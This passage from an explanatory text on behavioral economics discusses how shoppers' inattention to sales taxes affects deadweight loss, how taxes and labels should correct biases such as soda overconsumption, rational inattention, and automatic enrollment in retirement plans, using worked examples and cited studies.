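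Some participants received $20, and one of their answers counted for real. The experimenters drew a random price, and the participant bought the product if that price was lower than the most she had said she would pay. She therefore had no reason to overstate or understate her limit.

A shopper who would pay $10 without tax should give a tag price of about $9.26 under an 8 percent tax. If she says $9.80, she is acting as if the tax were about 2 percent, so her θ is about 0.25. Shoppers who faced no tax in either round gave prices averaging 42 cents lower in the second round, and Taubinsky and Rees-Jones adjusted the other groups' results for this decline.

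Average attention to the tax, θ, was 0.25 for the usual tax and 0.48 for the triple tax. These averages exclude people who failed questions about which tax applied. Including them lowers the averages to 0.11 and 0.29, so we can be more confident that attention rises with the tax than about its level.

The answers were too noisy to give a reliable θ for each person. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones instead asked shoppers who had faced a tax whether they would have given higher tag prices without it. Among those who had faced the usual tax, the answers matched their behavior closely:

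| Answer | Share of shoppers | Average θ |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6% | 1.10 |
| Maybe a little | 56% | 0.44 |
| No | 38% | −0.17 |

The negative figure could easily be a chance result from people who ignored the tax. After allowing for differences in prices and tax rates, Taubinsky and Rees-Jones estimated a variance of at least 0.132. The true variance is probably higher, since people who gave the same answer may still have differed. Their method assumes that people's answers are related to the prices they gave only through their attention to the tax.

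These estimates imply a loss of at least $3.89 in the shampoo example, about three times the $1.25 loss when all shoppers have the average θ. An economist who assumed full attention and calculated the loss from the fall in sales under the tax would get $5. Correcting only for average inattention would therefore leave her further from the right answer than making no correction.

Naming a maximum price is not much like ordinary shopping. This concern is less serious because Taubinsky found similar results in a separate experiment in which shoppers accepted or refused an offer. People who join an online research panel may also be unusual, which matters more for the exact size of the variance than for whether people differ.

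Morrison and Taubinsky (2019), in *Rules of Thumb and Attention Elasticities*, found that some online shoppers consistently underreacted to sales taxes while others consistently overreacted. If half of shampoo buyers had a θ of 0.5 and the other half had a θ of 1.5, the average would be 1, and total sales would suggest that everyone was paying full attention. But the loss would be $25, compared with $20 if everyone were paying full attention.

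### Raising a tax can make people notice it

Morrison and Taubinsky also found that both kinds of error shrink when more money is at stake. So when a government raises an existing tax, shoppers may start to notice the old part as well as the new part.

Suppose the tax on shampoo rises from $1 to $3 and every shopper's θ rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Shoppers used to act as if the tax were 25 cents, and now they act as if it were $1.50. The deadweight loss rises from $1.25 to $45. An economist who assumed that θ would stay at 0.25 would predict a loss of $11.25. She would expect the tax increase to add $10 to the loss, but it adds $43.75.

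These values of θ are close to the averages that Taubinsky and Rees-Jones measured for the usual and triple taxes. They point out that the triple tax may have attracted extra attention because it was unusual. But attention might increase further once people have had time to change their shopping habits. The experiment therefore shows that economists shouldn't assume a constant θ, but not what θ would be several years after a real tax increase.

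### Sellers with market power

The shampoo in these examples sells for what it costs to make. In practice, many sellers charge more, so some people don't buy a product that is worth more to them than it costs to make. A tax makes this problem worse.

Suppose a bottle still sells for $10 but costs only $8 to make. If everyone has a θ of 0.25 and the price before tax stays the same, a $1 tax at the till again reduces sales by 10 bottles. Each lost sale now also adds the $2 difference between price and cost to the loss, so the total is $21.25 instead of $1.25. This is more than the $20 an economist would calculate assuming full attention and no markup.

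In *Salience and Taxation with Imperfect Competition*, Kroft, Laliberté and colleagues (2024) modeled markups and differences in attention together and estimated their effects using data from American grocery stores and households. They found that households respond more to prices than to taxes, and that attention varies significantly between households. They concluded that consumers bear essentially all of a sales tax, and that a small increase in the tax does more harm than standard formulas imply.

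When sellers compete, buyers bear less of a tax the more attentive they are to it. In a 2020 version of the paper, Kroft and colleagues showed that the opposite can happen when sellers have market power. Sellers bear less of the tax when the buyers who are most sensitive to price are also the least attentive to the tax. An economist therefore needs to know which buyers overlook the tax, as well as how many do, to work out who bears it.

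## How are taxes and nudges judged when people err by different amounts?

A shopper who overlooks 75 cents of tax buys as she would if she noticed the whole tax and the price were 75 cents lower. Economists can measure many other mistakes in dollars in the same way. Suppose a case of soda is worth $9 to Norma when she considers her health. In the store she doesn't think about her health and acts as if the case were worth $13. Her mistake has the same effect on what she buys as a $4 price cut would have if she made no mistake.

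Economists call this $4 an internality, meaning harm that people do to themselves by mistake, such as the harm to her health that Norma ignores. The term is modeled on "externality", which is harm that people do to others. The internality can be larger than the amount Norma loses by making the mistake. If the case costs $10, she loses only $1, because it is worth $9 to her. If it costs $8, she loses nothing, because she would have bought it even if she had taken the harm into account.

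### The best single tax

Suppose half of soda buyers overvalue a case by $4, like Norma, and the other half value it correctly. A case costs $10 to make and sells for $10. Each $1 increase in price reduces sales by 40 cases, 20 in each group. With no tax, the biased group buys 80 cases too many and loses an average of $2 on each, for a total loss of $160.

A tax can discourage these purchases, but it also discourages people who aren't making a mistake. Suppose the tax is already t dollars and the government raises it by a cent. The people who stop buying are those who thought a case was worth almost exactly the $10 + t they were paying. Its true value to them is $10 + t minus their bias, and not producing the case saves $10. Each lost sale therefore produces a gain equal to the buyer's bias minus t. Raising the tax helps as long as the average bias of the people who stop buying is greater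 than the tax.

The best uniform tax therefore equals the average bias of marginal buyers, those whose decision a small price change would alter. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, prove this result and compare it with an older one, that the best tax on pollution or other externalities equals the average harm at the margin. As with overlooked sales taxes, it does not matter whether the mistake comes from inattention, false beliefs or weak self-control, only how much it distorts purchases.

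In the soda example, the average bias at the margin is $2. With a $2 tax, the biased group still buys 40 cases too many, and the other group now buys 40 too few. Each of these 80 errors costs $1 on average, so the loss is $80. In general,

loss = ½ × b × ((average bias − tax)² + variance of bias),

where b is again the number of sales lost per dollar, and the average and variance are those of buyers at the margin. The best tax eliminates the first term in the brackets. It can't change the second, because it adds the same amount to everyone's price. Here the variance is 4, which accounts for the remaining $80.

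Whether a tax helps depends on who responds to it. If the biased buyers liked soda so much that no plausible tax would make them buy less, only the unbiased buyers would cut back. The average bias at the margin would then be zero, and any tax would do harm, even though half of all buyers were making a $4 mistake.

### More general tax formulas

In 2012, Sendhil Mullainathan, Joshua Schwartzstein and William Congdon proposed summarizing any bias by its effect on demand. Allcott and Taubinsky extend their tax formula to buyers whose biases differ in any way. A nudge is a policy, such as a warning label or a reminder, that changes behavior without directly changing prices or removing options. In 2020, Emmanuel Farhi and Xavier Gabaix worked out how strong a nudge should be in a competitive market, using particular assumptions about how nudges affect people's utility.

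Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, build on this work by allowing for sellers with market power. Apart from any pleasure or distress that a nudge causes, their formula is

best tax = average bias + average harm to others − markup,

again for buyers at the margin. The seller's markup enters with a minus sign because a high price already discourages purchases. If soda sold for $2 more than it costs to make, the best tax in the example would be zero.

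These formulas treat a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. Bernheim and Taubinsky point out that many "sin taxes" on goods such as cigarettes and sugary drinks are regressive, meaning they take a larger share of income from poorer people. A government that cares about inequality would need to weigh this burden against the mistakes the tax prevents.

### Measuring the bias with light bulbs

To use the formula, an economist needs to know how large the bias is among people at each point on the demand curve. Allcott and Taubinsky measured this for compact fluorescent bulbs, which cost more than incandescent bulbs but last longer and use about a quarter of the electricity. They gave 1,533 Americans $10 each and asked them to choose between one fluorescent bulb and a pack of four incandescents at 15 different pairs of prices. Some participants then read that eight years of light would cost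 $16 with the fluorescent bulb and $56 with incandescents, while a control group read unrelated facts about bulbs. Everyone then made the 15 choices again, and the researchers carried out one of each person's 30 choices.

The information raised the amount people would pay for the fluorescent bulb, relative to the incandescents, by $2.30 on average. Allcott and Taubinsky treat this increase as the bias the information removed. Because they knew what each person was willing to pay beforehand, they could estimate the average bias of the people who would switch to the fluorescent bulb with each increase in a subsidy.

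| Subsidy increase | Share of all packages that switch | Average amount by which these buyers had favored incandescents | Average bias | Effect on welfare per package sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $1 | 12.6% | $0.50 | $2.11 | +$0.20 |
| $1 to $2 | 5.2% | $1.50 | $2.16 | +$0.03 |
| $2 to $3 | 2.8% | $2.50 | $3.41 | +$0.03 |
| $3 to $4 | 3.0% | $3.50 | $1.77 | −$0.05 |
| $4 to $10 | 1.7% | $6.65 | $1.77 | −$0.08 |
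| $10 to a ban on incandescents | 4.3% | $15.00 | $1.77 | −$0.57 |

Each welfare effect equals the share of packages multiplied by the difference between the bias and the amount by which buyers had favored incandescents. The best subsidy is $3, slightly more than many American electric utilities were offering. A ban has the same effect as a subsidy large enough to make everyone switch, and it loses 44 cents per package overall.

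The ban's estimated effect depends heavily on the people in the last row. They chose incandescents even when the fluorescent bulb was free and the incandescents cost $10, so their choices don't show how strongly they preferred incandescents. Allcott and Taubinsky assigned them a value of $15, based on participants' answers to a hypothetical question. If that value is changed to $12, the ban loses 34 cents, and if it is changed to $20, the ban loses 60 cents.

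### Does information remove the whole mistake?

These estimates depend on the assumption that the information is a "pure nudge," which corrects people's ignorance and inattention and does nothing else. In Bernheim and Rangel's terms, when a person chooses differently after reading the information, the earlier choice is excluded from the welfare-relevant domain. Allcott and Taubinsky say this assumption is perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach.

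The information might have persuaded people as well as informed them, like the rousing lesson on compound interest. To test this, Allcott and Taubinsky also told some participants about the drawbacks of fluorescent bulbs, such as their mercury content and slow warm-up. The effect was about the same, which is some evidence that the information didn't simply persuade people.

The information may also have corrected too little of the bias. Only about 30 percent of those who read it could later state the savings correctly, and its effect on them was 34 percent larger than average. Even if the estimated bias were 34 percent larger, the ban would still cause a loss of 22 cents. A larger concern is that many informed people were close to indifferent between two products whose lifetime costs differed by $40. They may have expected to break the bulb early, or still given too little weight to small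 savings spread over years. If remaining bias explains their indifference, Allcott and Taubinsky roughly calculate that the best subsidy is $8 and that the ban produces a gain of $1.22 per package. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a moderate subsidy than against a ban.

They also tested similar information in four large home improvement stores, where it had no statistically significant effect on which bulbs people bought. Shoppers there may have been less biased, or a busy store may have made the information easier to ignore.

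A simpler measure, like the one in the supermarket study of sales tax, compares the effect of information on sales with that of a price cut. Near the market price, the information increased the fluorescent bulb's market share by as much as a 94-cent price cut. But the average bias among buyers at that point was $2.11. Market shares can be misleading because they don't show which buyers would respond to a subsidy. Relying on them would have put the best subsidy at $1 instead of $3.

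### Measuring the bias with nutrition quizzes

Giving people information can't reveal their whole bias if they know that soda is unhealthy but drink more than they think they should. Allcott, Benjamin Lockwood and Taubinsky developed a different measure in 2019 to study taxes on sugary drinks, and Allcott and colleagues use it to study nudges.

The measure starts with two scores between 0 and 1. Nutrition knowledge is the share of 28 questions that a person answers correctly. Self-control ranges from 0, if she says she "definitely" has sugary drinks "more often than I should," to 1, if she says "not at all." The benchmark for an unbiased person is a knowledge score of 0.92, the average among nutritionists and dietitians, and a self-control score of 1.

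Economists then estimate how much less people with higher scores drink, and what price rise would reduce consumption by the same amount. By these estimates, one full point of knowledge is equivalent to a price rise of about $3.21 per 12-pack, and one full point of self-control to about $3.10. The 2,619 people in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues averaged 0.70 on knowledge and 0.41 on self-control. Their average bias was $2.56 per 12-pack, of which lack of knowledge accounts for only about 70 cents. Allcott and colleagues also assume that each pack imposes $1.22 in health costs on other people. If these averages hold at the margin, the best tax would be about $3.78 on a pack that costs about $4.

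That figure is too high for the country as a whole, because the researchers advertised for soda drinkers. Using the average self-control score among Americans, 0.77, would reduce the average bias to about $1.42.

Like the comparison with pharmacists, this method assumes that people who know more choose differently because of their knowledge, not their tastes. The self-control score needs a similar assumption, which is harder to accept. Someone who doesn't much like soda can truthfully say she never drinks more than she should, so the score may partly measure taste. The method also bases welfare on how much people think they *should* drink rather than on what they choose when they are thirsty, and most of the estimated bias depends on this judgment.

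### Labels that change the wrong choices

A tax adds the same amount to everyone's price, while a label can affect each person differently. In the earlier soda example, where half of buyers overvalue a case by $4, three possible labels each reduce the average valuation by $2.

| Effect of the label | Remaining error of the biased half | Remaining error of the other half | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
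| No label | +$4 | $0 | $160 |
| Everyone's valuation falls by $2 | +$2 | −$2 | $80 |
| Only the biased half's falls, by $4 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Only the other half's falls, by $4 | +$4 | −$4 | $320 |

All three labels reduce sales by 80 cases, so sales data alone can't distinguish them. But one label eliminates the loss and another doubles it. The harmful label is plausible, because people who already worry about their health may be the most likely to read a health warning. A tax couldn't reduce this loss, because the average error is now zero and the best tax is therefore zero too.

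A label can do harm even if it only corrects mistakes. Suppose instead that everyone overvalues soda by $4 and the government has imposed a $4 tax, so everyone buys the right amount. If a label fully corrects half the buyers and has no effect on the rest, the corrected half will buy too little because of the tax. The best the government can do is cut the tax to $2, which still leaves a loss of $80. Once a tax has been set to correct the average error, a label helps only if it makes people's errors more alike.

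Allcott and colleagues tested this with real labels. Participants chose between sugary and sugar-free drinks at various prices, then chose again with a nutrition label, a stop-sign warning, a graphic warning or no label. About a fifth of them received the drinks they had chosen. On average, the labels reduced what people would pay for the sugary drink by 43 cents per 12-pack, but the effect varied widely and was smaller for people with more bias. The graphic warning's effect on those who said they "definitely" drank too much was just over a third as large as its effect on everyone else.

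Allcott and colleagues estimate that, with no tax, the labels increased total surplus by 11 cents per 12-pack, compared with 18 cents if they had affected everyone equally. With the best tax already in place, the labels would reduce surplus by 7 cents. The graphic warning reduced valuations the most, by 51 cents compared with 45 cents for the nutrition label, but its estimated benefit was slightly smaller, 10 cents compared with 12. These differences are too small to rank the labels with confidence.

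A second experiment asked 1,267 people to choose between leasing a car that gets 23 miles per gallon and one that gets 30. The benchmark for an unbiased choice was what each participant had earlier said they would pay for each car if gas were free, minus the cost of gas for the miles they drive. Fuel economy labels reduced the average valuation of the less efficient car by $59 a year. If the effect had been the same for everyone, the labels would have produced a gain of $4.36 per car, but because it varied between people, the estimated result was a loss of 7 cents. The estimates are very imprecise. When the four labels are analyzed separately, three appear beneficial and one appears to lose $14.14 per car. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against fuel economy labels, although it demonstrates well that averages can be misleading.

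### When the nudge itself is unpleasant

These calculations leave out how people feel about the labels. Participants told Allcott and colleagues that they would hypothetically pay, on average, about $2 to have the nutrition label on a 12-pack and about $1 to avoid the graphic warning. Both amounts are far larger than the benefits estimated above, so including them would clearly favor the nutrition label. People's dislike of the graphic warning also means that it isn't just a frame, because it affects their welfare directly.

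Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, found a similar problem with reports that compare a household's energy use with that of others. The reports increased welfare, but the usual evaluation methods overstated the gain because they left out significant costs to recipients.

### Nudges compared with taxes

*The Value of Behavioral Policies* (List, Rodemeier and colleagues, 2026) compares nudges with taxes and subsidies using more than 1,200 estimates from five markets. The average nudge to save electricity cut use as much as an 11 percent tax would, and the average nudge to get a flu shot worked about as well as making the shot free. In every market, nudges also changed behavior more cheaply than price changes did. But in every market except cigarettes, the best tax or subsidy produced more total surplus than the best nudge, because it could change behavior much more.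 For household energy, it produced about seven times as much.

The main estimates assume that nudges reduce mistakes. List and colleagues found that the ranking of policies stayed the same when they assumed that nudges improve choices less fully. But we can't tell from average effects on behavior whether a nudge reached the people who were making mistakes. This uncertainty matters more for their estimates of the benefits of nudges than for their finding that nudges are usually too weak to replace taxes.

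### When is it better to remove the choice?

Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, argue that people's mistakes, even serious ones, aren't enough to justify a government choosing for them. A restriction helps people who would have chosen badly and hurts people who had good reason to choose something else. Whether it does more good than harm depends on what people want and how often people with each set of preferences choose badly.

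One of their results shows how little a planner may know about this. Suppose treatment A would cure 60 percent of patients and treatment B would cure 50 percent, but nobody knows how far these groups overlap. If the planner requires everyone to take A, 60 percent recover. If patients choose for themselves, the share could be anywhere from 10 to 100 percent. Both extremes are possible when the overlap is as small as it can be, 10 percent, because every patient can then be cured by at least one treatment. Everyone recovers if all patients choose correctly, but only the 10 percent whom either treatment would cure recover if all the others choose wrongly. A planner who knows exactly how well each requirement would work therefore still can't tell from that whether to impose one.

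Evidence that patients sometimes choose badly rules out the top of this range, but free choice could still be much better than requiring A. A planner also can't assume that people who choose better should always have more options, because Manski and Sheshinski give a numerical example in which the best set of options doesn't steadily grow as people become more rational. They conclude that economists should treat planners as boundedly rational too, and should stop claiming to have found the best policy when the data are consistent with many combinations of preferences and mistakes.

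## Is inattention a mistake or a sensible saving of effort?

The tax calculations so far treat a purchase as an error if the shopper overlooked the tax. But working out a tax takes effort, and the effort may not be worth it. Christopher Sims and other economists developed the theory of rational inattention, in which people choose how much to notice by weighing the effort against the expected gain from a better decision. A shopper who ignores a small tax is behaving sensibly under this theory, whereas calling her inattention a mistake assumes that noticing the tax would have been worth the effort.

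Suppose Norma buys shampoo every month, and each extra dollar she notices in the price reduces her purchases by 0.2 bottles a month. If she ignores a $1 tax added at the register, she buys 0.2 bottles a month too many. Those extra purchases are worth an average of 50 cents a bottle less to her than she pays, so ignoring the tax costs her 10 cents a month. If the tax is $3, she buys 0.6 bottles a month too many and loses an average of $1.50 a bottle on them, or 90 cents a month.

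Now suppose keeping track of the tax takes 15 cents' worth of effort a month, which is 30 seconds for someone who values her time at $18 an hour. Norma is then 5 cents better off ignoring the $1 tax than keeping track of it, but 75 cents worse off ignoring the $3 tax.

The loss from ignoring a tax grows with the square of the tax, so ignoring a small tax costs a shopper very little. Chetty and colleagues calculate that a person who spends $1,000 on a good, and whose purchases fall by 1 percent when the price rises by 1 percent, loses only $5 by ignoring a 10 percent tax. The products they tagged in the supermarket cost about $4.50 on average. By a similar calculation, a shopper who ignores the 7.375 percent tax on one of them loses one or two cents.

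Saving two cents on a single purchase is worth almost no effort. But a shopper could learn a rule, such as adding 7 percent to everything except food, and use it for years, so the effort of learning it should be compared with her total losses on all those purchases.

Ignoring a tax can also be both a sensible saving of effort and a mistake. Norma doesn't know how large the tax is when she decides whether to work it out. If she guesses that it is about $1 when it is $3, ignoring it is sensible given her guess, but still costs her 75 cents more than working it out. Whether that counts as a mistake in Bernheim's sense depends on whether she already had information that should have corrected her guess.

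### What is a clearer price tag worth?

Suppose the store starts printing the full price on the shelf, so Norma no longer has to work anything out. The table shows the monthly effect if shampoo sells for what it costs to make and the price before tax stays the same.

| Tax | What Norma did before | Change in bottles bought | Her gain | Lost tax revenue | Change in total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
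| $1 | Ignored it to save effort | −0.2 | $0.10 | $0.20 | −$0.10 |
| $1 | Never thought of it | −0.2 | $0.10 | $0.20 | −$0.10 |
| $3 | Worked it out, at a cost of $0.15 | 0 | $0.15 | $0 | +$0.15 |
| $3 | Never thought of it | −0.6 | $0.90 | $1.80 | −$0.90 |

With a $1 tax, it makes no difference why Norma ignored it. With a $3 tax, if she was already working out the full price, the tag only saves her that effort. If she had overlooked the tax, the tag helps her much more, but it reduces total surplus because the government loses more revenue than she gains.

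A sign that reminds shoppers about sales tax without giving the full price still leaves Norma to do the arithmetic. If she had been ignoring the $1 tax to save effort and the sign makes her work it out, she gains 10 cents from better purchases but puts in 15 cents' worth of effort, a net loss of 5 cents. If she had overlooked the $3 tax, she gains 75 cents after subtracting the value of her effort. So a campaign to draw attention to a tax can hurt people who had good reason to ignore it.

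The deadweight loss formula leaves out the effort of working out a tax, as Chetty and colleagues acknowledge. When Norma works out the $3 tax, the formula gives a loss of 90 cents a month, but the loss including her effort is $1.05. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones calculated in a 2016 working paper that allowing for the extra attention a higher tax attracts increased the estimated efficiency cost of sales taxes by 336 percent. If that attention takes effort, the true cost is even higher, because the estimate leaves the effort out.

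### How much should attention rise with the tax?

If people ignore taxes to save effort, they should be more attentive when more money is at stake. Morrison and Taubinsky derive this prediction from several models. In the simplest, a shopper starts with a guess about the tax and can find out the actual tax with a fixed amount of effort.

Suppose Norma sees an item for $10 and thinks there is an even chance that it carries a $1 tax, which it does. Finding out takes effort she would pay 15 cents to avoid. If the item is worth $10.60 to her, checking gives her a 50 percent chance of avoiding a 40-cent loss. That is worth 20 cents, so she checks, finds the tax, and doesn't buy. If the item is worth $10.80 to her, checking is worth only 10 cents, so she buys without checking and loses 20 cents.

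She is indifferent about checking when the item is worth $10.70. An economist who sees only her purchases would conclude that she responds to the $1 tax as if it were 70 cents, which is an attention weight, θ, of 0.7. If the possible tax is $3, she buys without checking only when the item is worth more than $12.70. She then responds as if the tax were $2.70, so θ is 0.9. She ignores 30 cents of the tax in both cases, which is a smaller share of the larger tax.

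Someone who starts with too high a guess overreacts to a small tax, and her θ should fall toward 1 as the stakes rise.

### The shopping experiment

Morrison and Taubinsky tested these predictions with 1,534 online shoppers from the 45 American states with sales taxes. Each shopper considered three household products in three online "stores": one with no tax, one with the usual tax in her city and one with triple that tax. For each product in each store, she said whether she would buy it at a range of shelf prices from $4 to about $14. One shopper in three received $16 and had one of her decisions carried out.

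Average attention, θ, was 0.48 with the usual tax and 0.79 with the triple tax. Attention also rose with the shelf price. With the usual tax, θ averaged only 0.23 at the two lowest prices.

Shoppers gave a tax of a given dollar amount about the same attention whether it came from a high rate or a high price, which suggests that the tripled tax rate did not attract attention just by being unusual. The curve that Morrison and Taubinsky fitted to their results gives an average θ of about 0.38 for a 50-cent tax, 0.66 for a $1 tax and 0.90 for a $2 tax. Shoppers therefore ignored about 31 cents of the first tax, 34 cents of the second and 20 cents of the third. These amounts are roughly what the simple model implies, although an average can hide large differences between people.

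To study those differences, Morrison and Taubinsky grouped shoppers by their decisions about one product and measured each group's attention from decisions about the other two, so that a stray answer couldn't affect both steps. The less responsive three-quarters of shoppers had an average θ of 0.25 with the usual tax and 0.64 with the triple tax. For the most responsive quarter, the average rose from 1.04 to 1.20.

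The larger increase in the less responsive group fits the theory. The tax this group ignored rose by more than 40 percent, while in the example Norma ignored 30 cents both times. The model can explain this if some shoppers never found it worthwhile to check the usual tax. But that flexibility makes the size of the response a weak test of the model. Nobody observes how much effort checking takes shoppers or what they initially guess, and none of Morrison and Taubinsky's five formal predictions specifies how much attention should change.

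The most responsive quarter is harder to interpret, because its average moved further above 1. The change could be due to chance. Morrison and Taubinsky also point out that the group probably contains both people who underreact and people who overreact, and that those who underreact may have adjusted more. They estimate that some shoppers had a θ of at least 2.21 with the usual tax, and that some reduced their θ by at least 0.94 when the tax tripled. After allowing for sampling error, those minimums fall to 1.55 and 0.16. The evidence that some people overreact is therefore stronger than the evidence that they correct themselves by much when the tax rises.

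Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the results. About 70 percent of shoppers knew their local tax rate to within half a percentage point, yet their average θ was still 0.55 with the usual tax. Among the 63 percent who could work out the tax on an $8 item to within five cents, the average was 0.52.

The experiment is good evidence that attention responds to money, but not that people allocate their attention well. Chetty and colleagues mention a different theory, in which cues such as the visibility of a price trigger attention. A high price might prompt a shopper to think about tax without weighing the costs and benefits of doing so. Calculating the tax would then reduce any overreaction or underreaction to it. Her attention would rise with the stakes, but she might still overlook many taxes that were worth calculating.

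### Conditions for sensible inattention

Economists can also test whether inattention is a sensible saving of effort without specifying how much effort attention takes. Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean set out two conditions for this test in 2015. The first is that people make the best use of whatever they have noticed. If a person would have done better by choosing B every time she chose A, saving effort can't explain her choices, whatever effort attention takes.

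The other condition concerns how people divide attention between decisions. Suppose someone picks the right answer 90 percent of the time when it pays $1 and 70 percent of the time when an equally difficult question pays $10. On average, she earns $0.90 on the first question and $7 on the second. If she swapped her levels of attention, she would earn $0.70 and $9 with the same total effort. Her choices therefore can't be the best ones for her, however much or little she dislikes effort.

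If she instead gets 70 percent right for $1 and 90 percent right for $10, she passes the test. The extra accuracy would have earned her 20 cents on average on the $1 question, where she didn't make the effort, and it earned her $2 on average on the $10 question, where she did. So the extra attention must cost her between 20 cents and $2.

The average shopper in Morrison and Taubinsky's experiment passes a rough version of this test. Suppose Norma matches that average, with a θ of 0.48 for the usual tax on shampoo ($1) and 0.79 for a triple tax ($3). Her purchasing errors cost about 7 cents in total. If she swapped the two levels of attention, the errors would cost about 25 cents. But the average can pass even if many individuals fail, and passing doesn't show that a person weighed anything up, because someone who automatically looks harder at large sums would also pass.

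### Is the estimated cost real effort?

Rational inattention models often measure attention by how much uncertainty it removes, using a formula from information theory. If Norma starts with even odds on whether an item carries a tax, becoming 90 percent sure removes about 53 percent of her uncertainty, so in these models it takes about 53 percent as much effort as becoming certain.

As Morrison and Taubinsky note, Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that this kind of cost makes choices follow the logit formula, in which people choose more valuable options more often. Economists had long used the same formula to describe people who pay full attention but whose tastes vary.

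Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two contracts. One is worth $1 more, but which one it is changes each time, and she picks it 88 percent of the time. An economist could explain this in at least three ways:

- Her tastes vary, and when she picks the other contract, she likes it better. She loses nothing.
- She slips without saving any effort. She loses 12 cents per choice on average.
- She limits her attention because it is costly. She loses the same 12 cents and also spends about 16 cents' worth of effort, so she falls 28 cents short of a perfect and effortless choice.

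Only the slips are mistakes, although costly attention causes the largest shortfall. The success rate is the same in each case, so an economist can't use it to tell which explanation is right. Varying the stakes can provide evidence against some explanations, as in the shopping experiment. But if people slip less often when more is at stake, an economist can still describe the slips as an attention cost.

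Bernheim and Taubinsky argue that labeling part of a fitted model as a bias assumes an answer to a question about welfare. The same is true of labeling it as a cost. If Norma ignores the $3 tax on shampoo, an economist can always say that she would pay at least 90 cents a month to avoid the effort of noticing it. She was right to ignore the tax if that effort is real, but if the figure was only chosen to make the model fit, she may have lost most of the 90 cents.

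The size of the estimated cost helps distinguish a mistake from a sensible saving of effort. At $18 an hour, 90 cents is three minutes' work, which is a lot for one tax on one product. In the earlier example based on Patel's model, shoppers stop noticing a good worth $10 to them when its price rises to $6. This is a sensible saving of effort only if considering the good takes effort worth at least $4 to them, or if they badly underestimated the good's value. Patel cites survey experiments in which a high price affected which smartphones half of the students considered, so people do seem to use shortcuts of this kind. But a good shortcut shouldn't often make shoppers miss out on $4 of value to spare them a brief look at a product.

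Even a large cost might be real, because effort can be unpleasant as well as time-consuming. Morrison and Taubinsky point out that some people may dislike thinking about taxes. An economist could ask people how tiring or unpleasant the task is, time them, or see what they would pay someone else to do it. This evidence could make a cost more or less believable, but purchases alone cannot show that anyone felt it.

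### Shoppers who knew the tax

Several months after the supermarket experiment, Chetty and colleagues surveyed 91 customers as they entered the store. Three-quarters gave the sales tax rate to within half a percentage point, and the typical customer correctly classified seven out of eight goods as taxed or untaxed. The most common errors involved cola, which is taxed in California, and cookies, which are not.

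The survey found that most shoppers understood the tax, so they probably didn't ignore it because they didn't know about it. But this finding also makes it harder to call their purchases mistakes. In Bernheim's framework, an economist should exclude a choice only if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. By this standard, Chetty and colleagues assumed a misunderstanding at the shelf that their survey didn't demonstrate. Bernheim and Taubinsky complain that researchers often give too little attention to justifying such exclusions.

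In a March 2007 draft, Chetty and colleagues had themselves drawn a different conclusion from the survey. They reasoned that shoppers knew about the tax and so "must choose not to compute" the full price. They explained this with a model in which working out the price takes effort, and they measured welfare as the benefit of what people consume minus that effort. In the later version, they say the data can't distinguish between this model and others.

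If an economist can't exclude the purchases people make when the tax is hidden, she can conclude much less about welfare. Suppose Norma buys 0.6 fewer bottles a month when the price tag shows the $3 tax. Her choices with that tag imply that it makes her 90 cents better off. Her choices without it, taken at face value, imply that those bottles were worth more to her than the full price, so giving them up makes her 90 cents worse off. If both sets of choices count, P* can't show whether the tag helped her.

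One reply is that people can know about a tax and still not think of it when they buy, just as a visitor to London can know which way the traffic comes and not think of it when crossing the street. Many customers told the researchers that they did not think about taxes while shopping. Bernheim and Taubinsky accept that people sometimes fail to use what they know, and cite as an example shoppers who underreact to sales taxes despite being able to calculate them.

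Chetty and colleagues also have more direct evidence. They showed a class of undergraduates a photograph of products with ordinary price tags and asked for the total bill at the register for any two of them. Only 18 percent came within 25 cents of the correct total including tax, compared with 75 percent when the photograph showed the new tags. So most students left out the tax even when asked about the bill. This is closer to what Bernheim asks for, but the students weren't shopping, and some may have answered quickly because a careful answer wasn't worth the effort.

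The objection matters less for measuring what shampoo is worth than for deciding whether anyone made a mistake. If Norma ignores the tax to save effort, her purchases partly reflect that saving, so they still overstate what the shampoo is worth to her. The economist therefore has good reason to value the shampoo using Norma's choices with the clear tag, even if she understood everything without it, but must then count her effort separately. The tag is also no longer a pure frame, because it directly affects her welfare by saving her effort.

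To find out which reading is right, researchers could stop shoppers just after they pick a product off the shelf and offer a reward for correctly stating what they will pay at the till. The question may remind people about the tax, so it would help to then ask what they had in mind when they chose. A shopper who says she had forgotten the tax and puts the product back has revealed a misunderstanding and the choice she would have made without it, while one who says she knew the total would be a little more than the shelf price and keeps the product has revealed no misunderstanding.

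An experiment could also distinguish shoppers who forget the tax from those who choose not to work it out. Some shoppers would get a reminder that tax applies, some a device that shows the full price of any product they scan, some both, and some neither. If shoppers had been ignoring the tax to save effort, the scanner should change what they buy and the reminder should have little effect. If they had forgotten it, the reminder should change what they buy even without the scanner, and they might not use the scanner without the reminder. Asking shoppers what they would pay for the scanner would be less informative, because someone who never thinks about the tax would see no reason to want one.

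## Do people who keep a default prefer it?

Saving effort can also explain why people keep a default, the outcome they get if they do nothing. A shopper who ignores the sales tax on shampoo loses a few cents, but a worker who never looks at her pension contribution can lose thousands of dollars. Whether the effort avoided is real therefore matters more in the pension case.

Some of the earliest evidence came from a large American company that in 1998 began automatically enrolling new employees in its 401(k), a retirement savings plan run by an employer. Unless they chose otherwise, the company put 3 percent of their pay into a money market fund, a safe investment with a low return. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) found that 86 percent of these employees were in the plan by mid-1999, compared with 49 percent of those hired in the year before the change, who had to sign up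 themselves, even though the earlier group had worked there longer.

About 61 percent of the participants hired under automatic enrollment kept both the default contribution rate of 3 percent and the default fund. Only about 1 percent of participants hired the year before picked that combination. The company added 50 cents for each dollar an employee saved, up to 6 percent of pay, so anyone who stayed at 3 percent received half the available match. The default brought some people into the plan and probably kept others at a lower rate than they would have chosen.

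Later studies also found large effects on participation. Laibson, Madrian and Choi reviewed them and found increases of between 26 and 91 percentage points.

### How much more do people save in the end?

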